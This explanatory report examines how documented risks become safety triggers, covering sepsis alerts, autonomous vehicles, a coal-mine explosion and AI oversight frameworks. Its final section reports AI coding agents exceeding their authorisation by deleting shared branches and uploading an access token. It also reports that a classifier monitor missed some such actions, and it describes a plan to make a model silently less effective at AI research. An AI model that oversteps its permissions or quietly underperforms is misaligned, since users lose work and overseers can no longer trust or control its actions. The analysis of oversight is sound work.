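A trigger is a written agreement, made before anything goes wrong, on what will count as a warning and what people will do about it. Hindsight distorts judgement less when people agree on this in advance. Without a trigger, a hospital that knows its sepsis alert misses one case in five must decide during ordinary work whether this month's misses are bad enough to act on, and somebody will usually have a reason to wait.

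Getting from a sentence in a risk document to a trigger takes seven steps. For the invented sepsis alert, which catches 80 of every 100 cases, they could go like this:

1. Take a safety claim. The hospital's assessment accepts the alert because ward staff can cope with a miss rate of 20%.
2. Expose the assumption behind it. The company measured the 20% elsewhere, and the hospital assumes that the figure holds for its own patients and will go on holding.
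3. Choose an observable indicator, here the number of confirmed sepsis cases in which no alert fired before the diagnosis.
4. Set a threshold, such as 16 misses in 50 confirmed cases.
5. Name who or what responds. The hospital picks the safety officer, with a deputy for holidays.
6. Fix the response and its deadline. Within 24 hours of the sixteenth miss, the safety officer orders nurses to screen every patient by hand every four hours, and within a week sends the missed cases to the company.
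7. Update the safety case. The hospital replaces the 20% with a new estimate, or records why it thinks the result was chance.

Most risk documents already contain material for the first step. The second is harder, because authors seldom write down what they take for granted. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, offer a systematic way to find it. Engineers go through the safety case element by element and ask what foreseeable event in operation would defeat each one. For every such challenge, they then define what to monitor, how to judge it, and the point at which it counts as evidence against the safety case. The worked example is a self-driving vehicle that must detect objects on the road, and some of the results look like this:

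| What would undermine the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects objects less well than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the whole fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The roads differ from those in the tests | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range tested |
| Someone has changed the detection software | Version number | An unapproved version is running |
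| The camera has gone out of adjustment | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |

The last two triggers need no statistics, and a hospital could copy the one on software versions right away. That trigger would be an easy way to deal with a model card that describes an earlier version of the model.

In the example, the vehicle had comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in testing, so it would still meet the requirement after a 10% rise in misses. The trigger therefore leaves time to investigate, which a threshold set exactly at the limit of what is acceptable would not.

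After a trigger goes off, a responsible organisation assesses which parts of the safety case it affects. It then either acts, for instance by limiting speed or keeping vehicles out of certain places, or writes a rebuttal explaining why the system is still safe enough. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want rebuttals on record, which is sensible, because an organisation under pressure can nearly always find some unusual circumstance to explain the trigger away. But their method leaves the organisation to work out its response after the trigger and sets no deadline. A temporary restriction that applies automatically until somebody has written the rebuttal would be safer. They had also not yet observed whether monitors chosen this way work in operation.

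### Safety cases that change with the evidence

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) had already proposed tying a safety case to live data, with engineers continually revising the case while the system runs.

In a dynamic safety case, engineers repeatedly identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor data on those points, analyse whether the data still support the claims, and respond. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides by Habli, gives two examples of rules that software could apply. If traffic density reaches a limit that the argument assumed it would stay below, the software deletes the parts of the argument that relied on this assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

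One rule deletes part of an argument, which keeps the document accurate but does not change what anyone does with the system. The other at least assigns an urgent task to an engineer, although the engineer may only be able to inspect evidence, not restrict the system.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) criticises this early research for not explaining how to define the monitors concretely, collect the data, link a violation to the safety case or respond to it. The criticism is accurate, though the 2015 paper was only four pages long and meant to set out an idea. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, still describes practical applications as scarce.

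UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, fills part of the gap by requiring safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric's values must be measured rather than derived from theory, and if they fail to meet the threshold, the claim is falsified. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator on its own, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives. Smooth cornering doesn't qualify either if it has no bearing on crashes.

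A vehicle need not stop whenever an indicator is violated. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the safety case allows for, and only the record of the whole fleet can show otherwise. Even that record needs careful interpretation, because if incidents happen independently, a fleet whose underlying rate exactly meets the target still has about a 26% chance of two or more in 100 million kilometres.

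The standard therefore requires manufacturers to supplement lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, with leading indicators that give earlier warning, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet, and they base the time allowed for a response on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk.

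Ratiu and colleagues also describe two ways the arrangement can fail, and suggest monitoring for both. First, an indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim is false, because it catches only some of the ways the claim could fail. An accident that no leading indicator preceded shows that the set of indicators is inadequate. Second, violations can arrive faster than people can analyse them. A second violation before analysts have finished with the first shows that they are overloaded. Nobody has yet validated these extra monitors in use.

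UL 4600 gives less help with setting thresholds and with human oversight. According to Underwriters Laboratories, which developed it, the standard does not define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk, so each manufacturer has to justify its own thresholds. The current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the product normally operates without human supervision. A hospital can borrow the form of the indicator, but it has to work out for itself how to alert the night nurse to a violation.

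### An aircraft that taxis itself

Denney and Pai (2024) work through a numerical example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. An aircraft taxis along a runway by itself, using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The danger is that the aircraft drifts away from the centreline and runs off the side. Several barriers are meant to prevent this, including emergency braking and a backup that disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far.

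Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, meaning the time or number of events over which to count. An indicator for the accident itself might be no more than one overrun in a million taxi operations. That is useless as a warning because it detects a problem only after an aircraft has left the runway, so they derive further indicators for the barriers.

In 32 tests, the backup failed eight times, so it worked 75% of the time. Denney and Pai set a slightly stricter threshold of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations under the same conditions. Operators then let the aircraft stray for longer before the backup takes over, because they want to get aircraft off the runway faster. Measured against the original requirement, the backup now fails four times in ten operations. Denney and Pai insist on counting against the original requirement because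 operators could otherwise reduce the number of recorded violations just by relaxing it.

The updated estimate of how often the backup works combines the tests with the new results:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

After a similar update for how often the runway markings are obscured, the estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, about one and a half times the approved baseline but still in the "low" category. When operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate rises to about 24 per 100,000. This is fifteen times the baseline and above the approved level, possibly without any aircraft having left the runway.

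In what safety engineers call practical drift, people make small trade-offs that look reasonable, and the lack of accidents hides the loss of safety. Thirty years of flying had encouraged confidence in the Nimrod in the same way. Tracking the ratio of current to approved risk would reveal the drift before an accident did.

The example's threshold is only illustrative and would make a poor trigger. If the backup still worked as well as in the tests, three or more failures in ten operations would happen 47% of the time by chance, and airport staff would soon stop taking the trigger seriously. The update, by contrast, responds too little to the change because it combines 32 tests of the old setting with ten operations under the new one. It gives a success rate of 71%, although the backup worked only 60% of the time after the change.

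Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deliberately depart from this kind of averaging. In their method, confidence in a claim rises slowly while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops at once when violations occur. They tested it in a simulation of a car detecting traffic cones. When the car missed several cones, probably because something blocked its view, confidence fell and then recovered slowly. To keep the system from switching back and forth, they suggest acting only when the drop lasts for a minimum time or number of observations. The simulation supplied the true position of every cone, whereas real operators often learn the right answer late or never.

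Denney and Pai also ask when a set of indicators matches a safety case, and sketch a formal test of consistency. Let F be an operation that extracts the indicators from an argument, and G one that builds a bare argument around a set of indicators. They require two things:

- F followed by G gives an argument that the original one refines. In other words, the original contains the reasoning that justifies the indicators, and may contain more.
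- G followed by F gives back exactly the indicators one started with, so that no measurable part of the argument lacks an indicator.

For the hospital, this would mean that if the assessment relies on nurses screening dialysis patients every four hours, somebody has to measure whether they do. And if the hospital counts missed cases, some claim in the assessment has to depend on the count. This check is good for finding gaps, but so far Denney and Pai leave out changes such as replacing a barrier. A safety case could also pass the check with a badly chosen threshold or with nobody assigned to respond.

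### How many misses are too many?

Suppose the hospital reviews its sepsis alert after every 50 confirmed cases. If the alert really misses 20%, the hospital should expect about ten misses, but luck will produce more in some batches and fewer in others. The probability of 16 or more follows from the binomial distribution, which assumes that cases are independent:

P(16 or more misses) = sum over k from 16 to 50 of C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50 − k) = 3.1%

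C(50, k) is the number of ways the alert can miss exactly k of the 50 cases. Replacing 0.2 with a higher miss rate gives the chance that the review detects a deterioration.

| Act at | False alarm (true miss rate still 20%) | Detection if the rate is 30% | Detection if the rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 misses | 11.1% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 misses | 3.1% | 43% | 90% |
| 18 misses | 0.6% | 22% | 76% |

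A threshold of 16 looks like a reasonable compromise. With about five reviews a year, the hospital would have a false alarm roughly once every six or seven years and a 90% chance of noticing in a single review that the miss rate had doubled. In a single review, it would overlook a rise to 30% more often than not. If such a rise would be unacceptable, the hospital needs either a larger batch or a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

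Larger batches take longer to fill, and this delay is the trigger's main weakness. At five confirmed cases a week, 50 cases take ten weeks. If the miss rate doubles to 40% on the first day, the alert will miss about 20 patients in that time instead of ten. The safety officer can act a little sooner by keeping a running count and responding at the sixteenth miss, which would come after about eight weeks on average. This does not raise the number of false alarms, because any batch that reaches 16 misses early would also have at least 16 at the end.

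Collecting enough cases takes too long when the group of patients is small. If one in ten confirmed cases is a dialysis patient, the hospital will need nearly two years to collect 50 of them. It also has no need to wait for confirmation, because the company's model card already lists a miss rate of 45% for this group.

The hospital therefore needs a second trigger that a single case can set off and that doesn't depend on the alert, since its purpose is to catch what the alert misses. For example, the rule could require a nurse to take blood cultures and call the doctor within 15 minutes if a dialysis patient becomes newly confused or unusually cold, whether or not the alert has fired. The hospital can accept many false alarms from this trigger, because each one means only a set of tests and a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a missed case can be fatal.

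The single-case trigger also improves the review. A hospital can count a miss only if somebody diagnoses sepsis without the alert. If doctors tested only flagged patients, they would find hardly any misses, and the alert would look almost perfect. The safety officer should also search for late diagnoses, for example among patients transferred to intensive care. If the ward makes the alert less sensitive for a good reason, such as reducing nuisance alarms, the hospital must still count the extra misses.

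### Triggers in a coal mine and on an oil platform

Mines have used written triggers for years. A trigger action response plan describes normal conditions and several levels of departure from them, each with actions that staff must take. Coal gives off ethylene when it overheats, for instance, so staff at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, Australia, had to take gas samples every four hours when the air leaving the coal face contained between one and three parts per million of ethylene.

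On 6 May 2020, a methane explosion at the Grosvenor coal mine seriously burned five workers. The Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry (2021) examined the mine's plans and found that some worked much better than others.

Staff acted on the plan for unstable rock, raising it to Level 3 on the morning of 2 May, and a review team met that afternoon. The mine produced no coal on 3 May because workers spent most of the day pumping about 5,600 litres of resin into the loose rock. The resin gives off heat as it hardens, and the Board concluded that it had probably heated coal until the coal ignited the methane that burned the workers. This is a reason to assess the response to a hazard as carefully as the trigger.

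The plan for overheating coal failed differently. Signs of a small, intense heating were present in the gas data, but none reached the levels that the plan associated with a widespread one. The Board found several faults in the triggers:

- One gas ratio had a trigger of 0.2, apparently ten times too high. By the time coal reaches that ratio, its temperature is above 100°C. When coal at the mine ignited again on 8 June, the ratio had still not passed 0.2, but it had been above 0.02 since about 4 June.
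- Some triggers joined two conditions with "and". One trigger for evacuation required at least 3 parts per million of ethylene and at least 53 litres of carbon monoxide a minute. With 52 litres, no amount of ethylene would have set it off.
- The mine had no trigger for gas in one of the places where a small heating was likely to show. A consultant had recommended one in January 2020.

Staff could have followed this plan exactly and still had no timely warning. The consultant's advice might not have been enough either. The Board thought the recommended gas ratio of 0.1 was still too high, and that the proposed triggers for the air leaving the coal face would not necessarily have detected a small heating. An expert witness agreed that mines can set triggers too high when they derive them from earlier workings or laboratory tests. The hospital runs a similar risk when it takes its 20% figure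 from the company's tests. Poor measurements can also weaken a well-chosen trigger. After a 2018 fire at another Queensland mine, inspectors found evidence of badly sealed boreholes and thought this might have affected how staff applied the plans, according to Mining Monthly's *Inspectorate releases preliminary findings on North Goonyella fire*.

Grosvenor mine lacked perhaps its most important trigger, a rule obliging a named person to slow production when it reached the capacity of the methane drainage system. Everyone concerned could have known that limit, which was about 70,000 tonnes of coal a week, but the mine regularly produced far more. Methane exceeded its limits in 14 reported incidents between 18 March and 21 April. The company's chief executive told the inquiry that he expected managers to cut production when there was more gas than the system could drain, but they did not. In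 emails in the first days of May, somebody raised the question of mining less, but nobody pursued it, and the senior manager on site wanted to "keep cutting".

Offshore oil and gas operators use a manual of permitted operations for this kind of limit, typically laid out as a grid. The rows list activities such as crane lifts, welding or helicopter landings, and the columns list conditions such as high wind, a fire pump out of service or another risky job nearby. Each cell shows whether the activity may go ahead, may go ahead with extra precautions, or must stop. A supervisor who finds a broken fire pump can look up whether welding may continue instead of arguing about it with a colleague who is behind schedule.

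A trigger action response plan starts from a warning sign, whereas the grid starts from the work people want to do, which suits many AI systems. A hospital could add a row for the sepsis alert and a column for "new software version, not yet tested here", with the entry "use only with screening by hand". But supervisors under pressure can ignore a grid, like any other document, and the emails from Grosvenor are a reason to check whether they do.

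### When the system should stop without waiting for a person

Triggers often hand the problem to a person. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers, 34 of whom described how their systems handled errors and violations. The most common answer was notifying a human operator, at 30%, followed by handing over control to the operator, at 20%, while autonomous action by the system accounted for 16%. The sample is small, but the preference makes sense because a notification is simple to build and leaves the difficult judgement to the operator.

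A person should not be the responder if there is too little time for them to act. The designer should compare the time between the first visible sign and the harm with the time people take to respond under realistic conditions. Better instructions cannot make up for a large shortfall. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator.

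A second reason to automate the response is that some failures are rare. Overseers who almost never see a failure tend to stop looking, as Uber's operator did, and get no chance to practise. A machine that checks one condition keeps checking however rare failures are, although somebody still has to test it regularly.

The third reason is that there are too many alerts. If a trigger goes off 60 times in a shift and each check takes five minutes, the checks alone take five hours. Overseers will dismiss most alerts without properly checking them, as hospital staff do with prescription warnings. The designer can make the trigger more selective or let the system take the cautious option itself, so that the overseer handles only the cases that need judgement.

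The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already ranks these options. Manufacturers must reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures, including alarms if necessary, and only then through safety information and training for users. For the documented weakness in dialysis patients, the company would first try to improve the model. If the weakness remained, the software could automatically put every dialysis patient with worrying vital signs on the doctor's list. The one-line warning to nurses would come last. Some protective measures still depend on people, since an alarm requires somebody to respond to it.

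Automatic responses can fail too. MCAS helped to bring down two airliners because it acted on a single faulty sensor, so an automatic trigger needs a check on its own measurements. Someone also has to connect it to the action it should start. Queensland law required mines to have a methane detector that would cut the power to the main cutting equipment when methane in the air leaving the coal face exceeded 2%. The Grosvenor mine had a detector in the right place but had not set it to cut the power, and inspectors ordered the mine to comply less than a month before the explosion. The omission probably did not cause the explosion, since methane was below 1% until moments before it and the Board found no evidence that electrical equipment was the cause. But a required safeguard was not working, and the mine's managers could have discovered this with a simple test.

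Finally, stopping has to leave people safer. If the housing benefit system holds back its recommended rejections when errors rise, applicants wait longer, but nobody wrongly loses money as long as existing payments continue. If the sepsis alert switches itself off, the ward gets no warning for the 80% of cases that the alert would have caught. A safer automatic response would leave the alert running and add a doctor's review for every patient at risk. In both cases, the system can take the cautious step at once, and a named person can decide later, with more time and information, whether to return to normal.

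## Which proposals would build such triggers into AI governance, and have they been tested?

Several recent proposals set out how an organisation should plan its oversight of an AI system, and some include most of the seven steps in the sepsis example. They usually cover what to watch and who should watch it, but seldom when that person must act. The evidence for them consists of worked examples, with no measurements of harm.

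### A template applied to four kinds of work

The oversight template by Gaube and colleagues starts with a description of the AI system and its overseers. Planners then specify which signals the overseers monitor and how often, how they judge risk, how they decide, and what actions they can take.

The hiring example goes furthest towards connecting a documented limit to an intervention. An imagined system uses recorded video interviews to score how well applicants fit a job, from 0 to 100%. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates them. The system's known limitation is that poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A tool warns the hiring manager of poor sound and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant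 independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and either the technician or a compliance officer can stop the rating module.

The example sets no threshold for intervention. All the overseers decide according to their training, their duties and "their own discretion", so a manager who is behind schedule could see the warning and still use the score. The template has a place for "decision thresholds", but none of the four published examples gives a number at which someone must intervene.

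In the air traffic control example, the AI predicts flight paths and possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. Controllers can accept, change or override a recommendation, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or switch off part of the system. This oversight could fail because of heavy workload or confusion over whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible.

The main overseer of automated insulin delivery is the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child. The system adjusts the background dose by itself, often while the patient sleeps. It can act on a false sensor reading, so patients compare the readings with their symptoms, test a drop of blood if in doubt, and suspend the automation if necessary. Alarms that grow louder help wake a sleeping patient. A trigger would be easy to add because the device already measures glucose continuously, but the example includes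 no glucose level or time limit.

The medical diagnosis example is the tool for head CT scans. Its documented weaknesses include scans where the patient moved or had previous surgery. Radiologists may accept or ignore any output. Critical findings, such as a bleed, are escalated under fixed rules, but these rules are triggered by the patient's condition, not by signs that the AI is failing. Senior staff review the tool's overall performance weekly or monthly, or after an incident, and can restrict or suspend it.

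### Matching the form of oversight to the level of risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, start from a risk assessment. An organisation rates how much the AI's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely an error is and whether anyone could detect it before it did harm. The combined rating determines the form of oversight:

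- At the highest risk, a "human in command" makes the decision and the AI only advises. The example is a bank loan, where a loan officer can also pause the system if it shows systematic bias.
- At medium to medium-high risk, a "human in the loop" approves the output before anyone acts on it. A school counsellor, for instance, checks a prediction that a student will drop out.
- At lower risk, a "human on the loop" monitors a system that acts by itself, such as one that schedules clinic appointments, and intervenes when something unusual happens.

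This determines how closely people should be involved, which helps an organisation decide where to use staff time, but it does not specify when those people should act. The loan officer may pause the system for bias, but the example does not define how large a gap between groups, over how many loans, would justify a pause. Like Canada's impact levels, the rating also does not preserve the specific finding an overseer would need.

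The ratings are also hard to apply consistently. In their worked example, Kandikatla and Radeljić assign loan approval to a human in command, but elsewhere they write that credit approvals typically need a human in the loop. More seriously, they recommend that a person confirm or control collision avoidance in self-driving vehicles, even though there may be too little time for anyone to respond, as in the Uber crash.

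### Reassessment triggers for criminal justice agencies

The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) comes closer to using triggers. A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, wrote it for police, courts, prisons and community organisations. Before buying a system, an agency records the system's risks and expected benefits in a classification memo. If the risk is substantial, the agency head should approve the memo in writing, and the agency should run a pilot of at least six months before deciding whether to go ahead. Vendors must disclose known limitations, and operators learn about them in training before they use the system.

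An agency should reassess substantial-risk systems every year. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* also lists five events that call for a new, full assessment immediately:

- an update changes the system's core functions, learning processes or decision logic;
- the agency applies the system to new uses or populations;
- there is evidence of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance;
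- someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem;
- relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

If the new assessment puts the system in a higher risk class, the agency should immediately start applying all the requirements of that class. If it finds the use is prohibited, the agency must stop using the system.

The first two events are good triggers because an administrator can usually see that they have happened. A prison that begins using a classification tool on women after testing it only on men does not need statistics to know that it must reassess. The third and fourth are weaker because any large system makes some errors, and without a numerical threshold staff can argue indefinitely over whether those errors amount to a decline. The framework's planning form has spaces for the thresholds that would trigger intervention and the conditions for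 suspension, but each agency has to fill them in.

The appendix also assigns the reassessment to vendors, who have a financial interest in keeping the system running. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's principle that agencies should not rely solely on vendors' claims. The list of events does not require an agency to restrict the system during the reassessment, so a faulty tool could keep affecting people's liberty for months.

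| | Gaube and colleagues | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Council on Criminal Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting document | Description of the task and system, with known limitations | Risk assessment of influence and consequences | Classification memo |
| Observable condition | Signals, but no numerical thresholds | Unspecified "anomalies" or bias | Five events, two of them easy to observe |
| Who must act | Named roles at each layer of oversight | A role such as loan officer or counsellor | Vendor reassesses; agency applies the result |
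| What they may do | Override an output, or restrict or stop the system | Approve, override, intervene or pause | Reassess, add safeguards or end use |
| Evidence | Four worked examples | Three worked examples | Three case studies of hypothetical uses |

### A complete trigger record for a hiring tool

The record below is an illustration based on the interview system from the hiring example, with invented figures and dates. The company using the system receives about 1,000 recorded interviews a month.

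| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In a test on 1,000 interviews, transcription errors lowered 60 scores by at least 10 points, mostly where the sound was poor and English was not the applicant's first language |
| Indicator | Share of words in the transcript that the software marks as uncertain |
| Threshold | More than 10% |
| Responsible person | The hiring manager for the vacancy, by name, with a named deputy |
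| Action | Watch the recording and rate the applicant without seeing the AI's score; the applicant cannot be rejected before this |
| Deadline | Two working days after the flag |
| Review date | 5 July 2027, or before any new version of the transcription software goes into use |

Gaube and colleagues' warning tool monitors the word error rate, the share of words transcribed wrongly. Calculating this rate exactly requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new interview, so the record uses a figure that the software can produce straight away. This figure applies to the recording and not to the applicant's nationality or accent, so the manager does not have to guess who might be at risk.

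In the invented test, the 10% threshold flagged 80 interviews, including 45 of the 60 with wrongly lowered scores. At 15 minutes each, 80 reviews take 20 hours a month. A 5% threshold would have flagged 200 interviews, including 54 of the 60, so the company would spend another 30 hours a month to find nine more wrongly lowered scores. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to reject a suitable applicant unfairly, and the company should record the reasons for its choice.

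The trigger misses 15 of the 60 bad scores, perhaps because the software assigned high confidence to words it had transcribed wrongly. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of unflagged interviews. There are 920 of these, so a sample of 50 would contain fewer than one bad score on average, and the company would need to combine several months of samples to learn much. It could also remove part of the hazard by testing each applicant's microphone before the interview.

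### From a written limit to a rule that software checks

The original limitation, that poor sound can make transcripts less accurate, is too vague for software to apply. A programmer has to replace "poor sound" with something the system measures, add a number, and choose an action that the system can carry out or enforce. For the record above, the rule could look like this:

```
IF    uncertain_words / total_words > 0.10
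      OR the transcript or uncertainty data is missing
THEN  hide the AI score
      assign the recording to the named hiring manager
      set a deadline of two working days
      block rejection until the manager enters a rating
LOG   the recording, software version, rule version,
      time of the flag and time of the rating
```

Without the second condition, a failed measurement would look like a good one. Before using the rule, the company should run it on old interviews with known transcription errors to check that it flags the right ones, and confirm that the block works.

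The 2025 Policy Cards proposal would apply this approach more widely. A policy card is a machine-readable file of operating rules that accompanies a deployed AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence). It states what the agent may do, must not do and must record, whereas a model card describes a model and its limits. Software can check a proposed action against the rules before the agent takes it.

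A machine-readable rule solves the delivery problem because it applies whether or not anyone has read the original document. Software can check that the rule is complete and correctly formatted, but not whether 10% was a sensible threshold or whether the hiring manager listened carefully. It could record that the manager played the whole interview, but the manager might have been answering email at the time. Some limits cannot be enforced this way at all, because no sensor can detect, for example, that an interview question was irrelevant to the job.

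### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, would object to starting with triggers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. He concludes, in a passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the tools. An agency can answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, even if that person rarely catches a mistake, and can then blame that person when harm follows.

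Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the related complaint that too many American state leaders plan how to introduce a system before deciding whether it is appropriate to use.

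The experiments on automation bias support Green's first claim, although Allegheny County's screeners did sometimes correct faulty scores. Green's remedy is limited because a justified system still makes mistakes. Even if a city showed convincingly that the invented housing benefit system was better than the old procedure, applicants whom it wrongly rejected would still need someone who could reverse the decision. Gaube and colleagues defend oversight for this reason, as one layer of protection against the risks that remain after technical safeguards. They accept that it cannot address every risk and that it may be impossible in some settings.

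The two positions conflict mainly over what an agency may assume when it approves a system. Green is right that the agency needs evidence that people catch a tool's errors if the case for the tool depends on their doing so. The agency can be less certain about oversight if the tool would be acceptable without it, because oversight is then an extra protection. A trigger record helps show which case applies. If a company cannot find 20 hours a month for the interview reviews, it knows before adoption that it cannot count on them.

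The Council on Criminal Justice's framework adopts part of Green's approach. Under it, agencies should define the problem first, compare AI with other solutions and be prepared to reject a system. They should normally treat the classification memo as a public record. For systems with substantial risk, a community committee can raise concerns and recommend changes. The agency still makes the decision, whereas Green wants public approval.

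### What a trial would need to compare

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) applies the Council's framework to police reports drafted by AI, public defenders' use of general-purpose tools, and the classification of prisoners. Like the four examples from Gaube and colleagues, these are worked case studies of hypothetical uses. Such studies can show that people can follow a method, and can expose gaps in a plan, but they can't show that the method prevents harm, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. A test of outcomes needs that comparison, and the method must be able to fail it.

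For the interview tool, researchers could recruit hiring managers and give all of them the same AI scores and the same written warning about poor sound. They would then assign the managers at random to three groups:

1. The first group has no trigger and decides which recordings to review.
2. The second group must review recordings that the software picks at random.
3. The third group must review the same number of recordings, but the software picks them with the 10% rule.

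The second group is needed because any compulsory review might make managers more careful. If the third group did better than the first but no better than the second, the benefit would come from the extra review rather than the documented finding.

The recordings could come from volunteers, so that no real applicant loses a job. A panel that has not seen the AI's scores would first rate every volunteer's suitability. The main outcome would be the share of suitable applicants whom managers wrongly reject, which fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight. The number of completed reviews would be a poor measure, because the software forces managers in two of the groups to complete them. Researchers should also count the suitable applicants rejected after other kinds of AI error, in case the trigger makes managers less careful with unflagged recordings. They should also measure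 how long the work takes.

Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose managers without the trigger correct 40% of the scores that poor transcription has wrongly lowered, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. If all decisions were independent, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² = about 94 decisions on wrongly lowered scores

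But decisions by the same manager tend to resemble one another. If each manager sees ten such scores and the correlation between the decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 179 decisions, or 18 managers. The comparison with random reviews would need more managers if the expected difference were smaller.

Most of the effort would go into making the work realistic. If 6% of interviews have wrongly lowered scores, as in the invented test, each manager must assess about 167 interviews to see ten such errors. Researchers could save time by making errors more common, but managers would then have more reason to stay alert than they would at work. Researchers would also need to spread the interviews over several weeks, under ordinary deadlines, to find out whether managers still review flagged recordings properly once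 the trigger has become routine.

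## Does the link hold for general-purpose models and AI agents?

The hiring managers in such a trial would use one tool for one task, so a planner could list most of the tool's failures beforehand. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, and harder still for an AI agent that uses such a model to work through many steps, such as running commands and editing files.

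The chain from a finding to an intervention is also longer. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI tests the model and publishes a system card. A second company may build a product on the model and decide which tools the agent gets and what it may do without asking. The user then sets the task and approves the agent's actions, often as the only overseer. A finding can get lost between the developer and the product company, or between the product company and the user.

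Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a failure often becomes visible far from its cause. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the developer may have trained it badly, the product company may have given it broader permissions than it needed, or an update may have changed the software it was working with. The user sees only the deletion and can't fix any of these causes.

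### From a system card to a default setting

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows an unusually clear path from a system card to a product. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own staff's agents were "overeager", meaning that they pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic documented this behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

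Claude Code's original safeguard made little use of this finding. By default, it asked users to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users had to pick out the overeager actions from many harmless ones.

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions before they run. It has more than 20 default rules about what to block, and several match incidents in the log. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete branches on the shared server. These rules protect users even if they haven't read the system card.

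In a test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

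Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The documented behaviour thus influenced both the default setting and the guidance. But the classifier is part of Anthropic's product, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model has to supply an equivalent check or leave the checking to its users.

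Users may not recognise a published limit when it affects their session. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it disclosed that it had held back the model's skills in some areas of AI research. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes users who still suspected the model of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. They had some reason for suspicion, because the system card for Fable 5, published in June, had described safeguards that would make the model less effective at such work without any visible sign. Anthropic revised that passage two days after publishing the card and later abandoned the approach under criticism. A user who gets poor code cannot tell whether it results from a documented limit or an ordinary mistake unless the product displays a notice when the limit applies.

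### How users supervise an agent

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't show whether users checked them carefully, and the same is true of Spanish police officers' agreement with VioGén. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They may have looked at plans more carefully, or they may just have had more opinions about how to do a job than about individual commands.

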